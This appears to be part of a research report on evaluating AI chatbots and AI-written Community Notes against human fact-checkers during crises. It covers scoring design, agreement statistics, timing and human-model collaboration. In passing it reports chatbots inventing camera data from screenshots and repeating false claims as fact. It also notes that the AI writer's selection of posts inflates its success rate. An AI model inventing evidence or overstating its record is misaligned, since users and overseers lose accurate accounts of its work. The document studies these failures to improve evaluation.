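| Hive | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 9 or 11 of 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

Hive's last result is uncertain because the article gives both a count of nine and a rate of 73%, which would be 11. Sightengine tied for first place on authentic images but came last on heavily altered ones. Its perfect score on authentic images is weak evidence, since a detector that wrongly flagged 18% of them would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 15 right.

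The lightly edited images show why each question needs its own mark. AI has altered them, but their captions are still true. An evaluator can make four test items from one authentic photograph:

| Picture | Caption | Has AI altered it? | Is the caption true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Accurate | No | Yes |
| Original | Wrong place or date | No | No |
| Better lighting | Accurate | Yes | Yes |
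| Changed meaning | Describes the added detail as real | Yes | No |

A chatbot that always answers "fake" gets only half the marks on each question. Knowing whether AI altered the picture also doesn't help determine whether the caption is true. The set should include fully generated scenes too. Two pictures from Minab make a natural pair. Iran's foreign minister posted a genuine photograph of the graves, which some opposition accounts called AI-generated (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), while the fake funeral picture circulated as real.

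Evaluators should score the place, date and photographer separately, with partial credit for a correct city or month. As with other claims, "cannot yet be determined" should earn credit when the evidence is insufficient, and a confident wrong location should score lower than that answer. Bellingcat instead gave models zero out of ten if they didn't try to identify a location, which suits a test of how well they find places.

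Evaluators should upload the image file instead of a link like those in Full Fact's questions. Two answers about an AI-generated picture of a rally in Wigan suggest that the models never accessed it. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the picture as the back of a bus, and ChatGPT as a car boot sale. To distinguish this problem from poor judgment, evaluators can first ask what the picture shows. *Mandela-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models look at famous images or rely on memory, similarly has a separate question about who is in the picture. It also includes a text-only question about whether a named person could have been at the event, which helps show how much of an answer comes from stored knowledge.

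The evaluator should also test each picture as the original file, a screenshot, a cropped copy and a compressed copy. In the Tow Center's test, some chatbots called a downloaded photograph AI-generated and a screenshot of it real, or the other way round. The evaluator should run each copy several times to see whether the answers vary more between copies than between runs of the same copy. Cropping may remove evidence, as it did in many copies of the fake Ostrovsky picture, which left out the background where cars merged into one another. A chatbot may therefore be less confident about a cropped copy, but it shouldn't call an authentic photograph fake because it was cropped. If a chatbot reports camera data from a screenshot that contains none, it has invented the data.

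The test should also include both neutral and leading questions, because people often ask about a picture after someone has called it fake. *Mandela-Bench* has one prompt that asks neutrally whether a picture is real or fake, and another in which the user says that it looks AI-generated because the faces seem wrong.

Finally, the evaluator should ask the chatbots about the same photographs before and after search engines index them. A news agency could supply unpublished photographs from a real event, along with the time, place and photographer. The evaluator would show them to the chatbots in private sessions, since posting them publicly would start the indexing. Before publication, a good answer would describe the visible clues and say that no earlier copy had turned up, without guessing the photographer's name. Once the agency published the photographs, the evaluator would run a reverse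 image search every 15 minutes, note when the first copy appeared, and ask the chatbots again.

The agency should leave a few photographs unpublished as a control. If a chatbot's score rises by 50 points on the published photographs and by five on the unpublished ones over the same period, about 45 points of the improvement come from publication, and the rest from chance or changes to the chatbot. A chatbot that does well only after publication could help people trace old pictures during a crisis, but it would be unreliable on pictures that eyewitnesses had just taken.

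## Comparing models with human fact-checkers

A reporter who receives an eyewitness's photograph can phone the eyewitness and ask for the original file. A chatbot usually has only the picture and a search engine. But reporters take much longer to answer, and they also make mistakes. Getting 75% of rumours right would be disappointing for a chatbot if fact-checkers working at the same time got 95%, and impressive if they got 60%.

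### What a fair comparison holds equal

The chatbot and the fact-checkers should judge the same claim, with the same evidence cutoff and the same time to work, and both should be free to answer "unproven". Most studies instead compare a chatbot's instant reply with a verdict that people reached later. On the afternoon of the Kirk shooting, a fact-checker who started at 4:30 pm and took two hours would have seen Patel's correction, which a chatbot answering at 4:31 could not have seen. A better verdict from the fact-checker might be due entirely to the extra time.

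Tests on old claims can favour the model instead. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which 15 models predicted PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims. Most of the claims predated the test, so a model with web search could have found PolitiFact's own article. According to the summary, models could do worse on breaking news.

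It is hard to give models and human fact-checkers the same evidence, because fact-checkers gather new evidence as well as reading what already exists. If a reporter phones a hospital at 3 pm and learns that no victims have arrived, no chatbot could have found that online at 2:30. An evaluator can give both the same saved pages and forbid further research, which tests their judgment. Alternatively, the evaluator can start both at the same minute, let them use any method, and collect their answers after ten minutes, an hour and six hours. This tests the whole service, including the phone calls, and shows whether the chatbot's early lead lasts.

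If fact-checkers can answer "unproven", the scoring also has to keep that answer separate from "false". In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking sentences could choose "Unsupported" or "Disputed", but the researchers counted both as "Inaccurate" when they calculated accuracy. Under that rule, someone who said during a crisis that nobody knew yet whether a claim was true would be scored as having called it false.

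### Grok, Perplexity and professional checkers

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted the fact-checking requests that X users sent to Grok and to Perplexity's account. They also hired professional fact-checkers to rate some of the posts that both chatbots answered. The figures have changed between versions of the paper. Wack and Warren give the main results of the September 2026 version, retitled *Fact-checking using AI*.

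| | February 2026 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| English-language requests, February to September 2025 | 1,671,841 | 1,555,275 |
| Posts that fact-checkers rated | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with a fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers' agreement with one another | 64.0% | 59.3% |

In the earlier version, Perplexity's agreement with the fact-checkers was 57.7%, and Grok agreed with them significantly less often than they agreed with one another. In the latest version, Grok's gap is only 1.4 percentage points. With 188 posts, chance could move Grok's figure by up to about seven points either way, so the study can't show whether Grok was better or worse than a typical fact-checker on these posts.

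The fact-checkers could choose "true", "false" or "uncertain", which is fairer than forcing a verdict. But they rated posts that the chatbots had already answered, so they may have had evidence that emerged after the chatbots answered. The latest figure is for Grok-3, which xAI has since replaced. In the February version, Grok did better through the API than through its public account.

An agreement rate of 58% doesn't mean that Grok was wrong 42% of the time. Suppose each fact-checker chooses the right answer with probability a, makes errors independently of the others, and is equally likely to choose either wrong answer. Two fact-checkers will then agree with probability:

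a² + (1 − a)² ÷ 2

Agreement of 59.3% implies that each fact-checker is right about 75% of the time. A model that was always right would therefore agree with a fact-checker only 75% of the time. If a model is right with probability g, and its errors follow the same pattern, its expected agreement is:

g × a + (1 − g)(1 − a) ÷ 2

Grok's 57.9% would correspond to an accuracy of about 73%. This estimate is only an illustration because it assumes that the model and the fact-checkers make independent errors, which they won't if they have all read the same mistaken report.

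### Why fact-checkers disagree

In *NewsBench* (2026), experts checking claims in AI-written news reached an agreement score of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their written reasons showed that they mostly disagreed about how strictly to apply the standard, rather than about the facts.

The same study shows that a model can be right when it disagrees with experts. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and experts had marked true. In 60% of these cases, the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. For example, one claim said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

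Giving human fact-checkers the same evidence may not make them agree much more. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five medical experts judged the same five claims from the same research abstracts. Their agreement remained low even after several rounds of feedback had improved the instructions. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that fact-checkers given the same pages would not agree on every rumour.

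Published fact-checks agree more often. Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues (2025), in *FACTors*, review three earlier comparisons:

| Organisations | Claims that more than one had checked | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker | 77 | 49 (64%) |
| PolitiFact and Snopes | 749 | 521 (70%) |
| Five Brazilian organisations | 142 | 97 (68%) |

After researchers adjusted for the different rating scales used by PolitiFact and Snopes, they found only one real conflict between the two. An evaluator who compares labels without matching the scales could therefore see a disagreement where the fact-checkers reached the same finding.

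These rates probably overstate how often fact-checkers would agree on a new rumour. Organisations publish when they think they have enough evidence, and the second to publish may have read the first one's article. Claims checked by more than one organisation are also unusual, making up only about 6% of the 118,112 claims that Altuncu and colleagues collected from 39 organisations.

A label also leaves out much of what a fact-checker knows. Several of the fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) struggled to explain exactly how they reach a verdict, and one mentioned "instinct". Some organisations, including Full Fact, write a verdict of a sentence or more to say which parts of a claim are true. An evaluator can ask both the fact-checkers and the chatbot for written verdicts like these, then have someone who doesn't know who wrote each one assign the labels.

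At least three people should rate each claim independently. The evaluator can then compare the chatbot with each person, and each person with the others. Claims on which all the raters agree should have a separate score, because a chatbot that contradicts a unanimous panel is more likely to be wrong than one that agrees with only some of a divided panel.

### A reply in a minute, a note in hours

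Grok is far faster than human fact-checkers. Wack and Warren found that its median reply came 59 seconds after the question, with the middle half of replies taking between 45 and 75 seconds. They used Claude to classify Grok's verdicts on 24,439 posts:

| Grok's verdict | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| True | 40.0% |
| False | 37.9% |
| Mixed | 20.0% |
| Declined to give a verdict | 2.1% |

To check Claude's classifications, two people coded 100 replies. They agreed with each other on 84% and with Claude on 74%. When both coders in a pair chose either true or false, agreement rose to 99% between the two people and 96–97% between each person and Claude. The totals for true and false are therefore much more reliable than those for mixed and declined.

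Claude classified only one of the 100 replies as declined, while the two people found seven and six. The 2.1% in the table may therefore be several times too low as a measure of restraint. The "mixed" category doesn't measure restraint either, because it combines partly true claims with noncommittal replies.

Grok answered quickly, but only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence.

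Community Notes covered far fewer of these posts. Only 3.3% of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's final sample had a note on display. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok about the post, and 82.7% of displayed notes appeared within a day.

The 3.3% coverage is low partly because X doesn't display notes saying that a post is accurate. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in the sample. Among posts that Grok judged false, where a displayed note was at least possible, coverage was 7.0%. That is still low, but it is a fairer figure to compare with Grok's.

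*Asking Grok*, by Michelle Bobek and colleagues, found a similarly small overlap in spring 2025. Of 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about, 4.9% received a note, whether or not it was displayed. This share is lower than Wack and Warren's 15.6% partly because Bobek and colleagues included jokes, translations and other requests. Among posts that users wanted to verify, 10% received a note.

The same study shows why the starting point matters when measuring speed. Grok replied a median of 2.7 minutes after being asked, while the first displayed note appeared a median of 21 hours after the post. But users typically asked Grok to verify a post about six hours after it appeared, so its typical answer came about 15 hours before the note. By then, Grok could draw on six hours of reporting, much more than it would have found in the first ten minutes.

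The answers also reached audiences of different sizes. A displayed note appears under the post for everyone, whereas Grok's replies had a median of 44 views. An early answer that few people see may do less good than a later correction that reaches most readers, and less harm if it is wrong.

When Grok and a Community Note disagree, they may be assessing different aspects of the post. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports that Grok and Perplexity rated as true between 21% and 28% of posts that Community Notes had deemed misleading. Wack and Warren examined 171 displayed notes on posts that Grok had rated true. According to Claude's coding, which nobody checked by hand, 57.3% of the notes called the main claim false. Another 37.4% did not dispute the main claim but objected to its framing, missing context, outdated information or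 a smaller detail. For example, Grok could confirm that a photograph is real while the note corrects its misleading caption.

### Notes that AI writes

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested AI-written notes on X itself. Their system used Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5 mini to decide whether to write a note. It wrote no note for 29.0% of the posts it examined because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and for another 6.9% because it had too little evidence. From November 2025 to January 2026, it published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 contributors gave 108,169 ratings.

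The raw results were mixed. X's algorithm classified 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human notes as "helpful", the status a note needs to be displayed. It classified 1.1% of the AI notes and 4.1% of the human notes as unhelpful. But X gave the AI access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the AI notes were usually written later than the human ones. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and the algorithm penalises notes with few ratings.

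Li and Bakker corrected for this in two ways. First, they compared individual ratings, scored as 0, 0.5 or 1. Politically moderate raters rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, but the gap was smaller among more partisan raters, especially those on the right. Second, they recalculated the notes' scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes still scored higher, at 0.21 against 0.18, but the difference in how many would have earned "helpful" status was not statistically significant.

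Contributors liked the AI notes mainly for their sources and neutral wording. When they gave a critical rating, they marked AI notes as incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% and 22.6%). They called AI notes unnecessary more often (36.6% and 25.7%), frequently because the system had corrected a joke or an opinion. The AI had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which are common in a crisis.

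These ratings measure how helpful contributors found the notes, and contributors can't know the truth in the first hours either, so an evaluator would still have to grade the notes for accuracy once the facts were known.

By mid-2026, AI was writing many of the notes in Community Notes, so it was no longer a purely human system to compare with AI. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work for the company that runs X, report that one AI writer produced 52% of helpful notes in June. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones.

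The writer is also closely related to Grok. It uses Grok 4.20 and a specially trained version of Grok, and it finds posts partly through users' questions to Grok. If Grok's reply matches a note, both may have come from nearly the same model. An evaluator who wants a human comparison therefore needs to remove the AI notes, which X labels. Even then, Grok may have changed how much people contribute. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a study in which the number of contributors, notes and ratings fell below the expected trend after Grok launched on X.

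### How newsrooms check under pressure

When Israel and Iran exchanged strikes in June 2025, European broadcasters had limited online contact with people in Iran and few sources outside governments and armed forces. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch* describes how they relied heavily on geolocation, which means matching the buildings, roads and hills in a picture with maps or satellite images. Swedish journalists, for example, matched videos of strikes with damage visible in satellite images.

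A newsroom check often takes several attempts. One TikTok video claimed to show Iran bombarding Israel on 17 June. A reverse image search by Maria Flannery of Eurovision News Spotlight found many recent copies and a similar picture on a CNN page about the 2003 Iraq War. The video on that page wouldn't play, so she searched news archives by hand and found footage of the bombing of Baghdad with the same buildings and lighting. If she had stopped when the CNN video wouldn't play, she would have had a strong suspicion but no proof.

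Journalists can also contact the source of the evidence for a claim. Posts used screenshots from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 as evidence that cargo planes had carried Chinese weapons to Iran. France 24 asked the company, which explained that the planes' apparent paths over Iran were only estimates of where they might be heading. Six days after the claim first appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about the same supposed flights, and six repeated it as fact. The chatbots had ample time for a search, but they could not ask Flightradar24 about the paths.

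Sometimes journalists have to withhold a verdict. Iranian state television showed vans and workshops that Israeli agents had supposedly used for drones, but the pictures had too few landmarks for anyone to work out where they were taken. France 24 consulted an expert on Iranian weapons, who gave useful context by explaining why such an operation was plausible but didn't verify the pictures.

All this takes time. Eurovision News Spotlight says journalists have about 30 minutes to find eyewitness footage before it gets lost among old and unrelated videos, and that this window is shrinking. The most thorough checks take far longer. Human Rights Watch published its investigation of the al-Ahli explosion 40 days afterward.

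Human fact-checkers also make errors. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE cited an AI detector's "95.94%" reliability as support for calling a video fake, but that number is only the tool's confidence in its own answer. RTVE also had better evidence, such as soldiers in the video who merged into one another. In a more damaging case, a Community Note wrongly disputed video that the broadcaster MSNBC had shown of an October protest. Columbia Journalism Review reports that screenshots of the note spread before contributors had finished rating it, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation. The New York Times's first headline about al-Ahli shows that large newsrooms can also publish too soon.

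These are individual cases, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate for newsrooms. To do that, an evaluator would have to save journalists' early verdicts as carefully as the chatbots', including those in drafts that editors blocked. Published articles leave out the errors that editors caught and the rumours that reporters abandoned.

### When the chatbot cites the fact-checker

A chatbot's correct answer may come from a fact-check that a person has already published. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* examines Grok's use of Factnameh, ASL19's Persian-language fact-checking service, during the 2026 Iran war. Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and investigations between 28 February and 8 April. Grok mentioned Factnameh three times on the day before the war, 147 times on the first day and 214 times on the second. By 8 April, Grok had mentioned Factnameh 560 times, across 17 languages.

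Many of the mentions concerned the strike on the girls' school in Minab. Factnameh began checking pictures within hours and traced key footage to the school, while other posts claimed it came from Pakistan or Afghanistan. Grok then helped its users when it correctly placed the footage in Minab and cited Factnameh, but Factnameh had made the discovery. Grok also gave wrong locations for pictures from Minab, so an existing fact-check didn't guarantee a correct answer.

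ASL19 counted mentions and didn't report how many replies were accurate, but other sources offer similar evidence. The Indian fact-checker BOOM noticed that Grok and Perplexity often cited outlets like itself, and some models corrected their answers after Full Fact published. Li and Bakker's AI cited Snopes in 3.9% of its notes, compared with 0.7% for human writers.

Citations reveal only part of a chatbot's dependence on human fact-checkers, because it can also use a news article that repeats a fact-checker's finding. Its results can also depend on whether fact-checkers let AI companies collect their web pages. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked the software that does this, and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did. A chatbot might therefore do better in countries whose fact-checkers allow access.

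An overall score can hide the difference. Suppose a chatbot and a team of fact-checkers assess 100 claims, and someone has already published a fact-check on 60 of them.

| | 60 claims with a published check | 40 claims without one | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, using published checks | 90% right | 55% right | 76% right |
| Fact-checkers, working from scratch | 70% right | 70% right | 70% right |

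The chatbot has the higher overall score, but it does much worse on claims that nobody has checked. If newsrooms replaced their fact-checkers because of that score, fewer claims would have a published check, and the chatbot's score would fall.

Human fact-checkers also use one another's work, as PolitiFact did when it listed Lead Stories as a source, so it would be unfair to forbid only the chatbot to read published checks. The evaluator should give the chatbot and the human fact-checkers the same access, and report separate scores for claims with and without a published check at the cutoff. In the first hour, most claims will usually have no published check.

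### People and models working together

A newsroom is more likely to give its fact-checkers a chatbot than to replace them with one, so a comparison should include fact-checkers using a model, as well as fact-checkers and models working alone. Few studies have tested all three on news, and their measures differ.

| Study and measure | Model alone | Human alone | Human with model |
|---|---|---|---|
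| Renault and colleagues, agreement with a professional checker | 57.9% | 59.3% | No result |
| Li and Bakker, notes with "helpful" status on the same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% | No result |
| De and colleagues, notes with "helpful" status on different posts | 14.1% | 9.0% | 1.8% |

The last row comes from *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026). They studied a feature that X introduced in February 2026, in which Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. The feedback worked in one respect, because contributors rated the final versions more helpful than the first drafts.

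The very low success rate of 1.8% may be largely due to how few people took part. The median joint note had five raters, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human ones. Miller and colleagues put the effective minimum for "helpful" status at ten ratings, so a typical joint note had almost no chance of earning it. Joint notes also tended to cover posts that had no other notes, and those posts may have been harder to check.

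AI appears to beat people in the same row, but Li and Bakker's raw figures show the opposite. Selection may explain some of the difference. X's AI writer uses a model to predict which posts are likely to get a helpful note, and it deletes notes that are doing badly. Both practices would raise its success rate without making it a better fact-checker. Li and Bakker avoided the problem of post selection by comparing notes on the same posts.

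Laboratory studies are more encouraging but less realistic. In *CANDY* (2025), people judged 140 claims from Chinese sources on their own, with a search engine, with GPT-4o, or with GPT-4o and web search. Those with GPT-4o and web search did best overall. The claims had known answers, so the study can't show whether the model would help people recognise a rumour that nobody can settle yet.

A poor model can make people's judgment worse. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed Americans political headlines with fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the model identified 90% of the false headlines, but it was unsure about 65% of the true ones and called another 20% false. Renault and colleagues surveyed 1,592 Americans and report, in the February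 version of their paper, that AI fact-checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones had in earlier studies. But when people knew that a check came from Grok, their response depended on their politics.

*Beyond AI advice* proposes that the person and the model judge separately before anyone combines their answers, so that the model can't sway the person. If each is right on 80% of true-or-false claims and their errors are independent, 94% of the verdicts they agree on will be right. An editor could then give the 32% of claims they disagree on to a second fact-checker, and check that the shared verdicts don't rest on a single announcement.

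A newsroom could compare the chatbot with fact-checkers during a real crisis by randomly assigning incoming rumours to the chatbot alone, to fact-checkers alone, or to fact-checkers with the chatbot. Random assignment would keep the easy claims from going mostly to the chatbot. All three groups would answer by the same deadlines, and the newsroom would save every verdict but publish only those an editor approved. The evaluator could later score every verdict against both the evidence labels and the outcome labels. The newsroom would also have to record how many hours its staff spent on each claim, since a small gain in accuracy may not be worthwhile if it leaves half the rumours unchecked.
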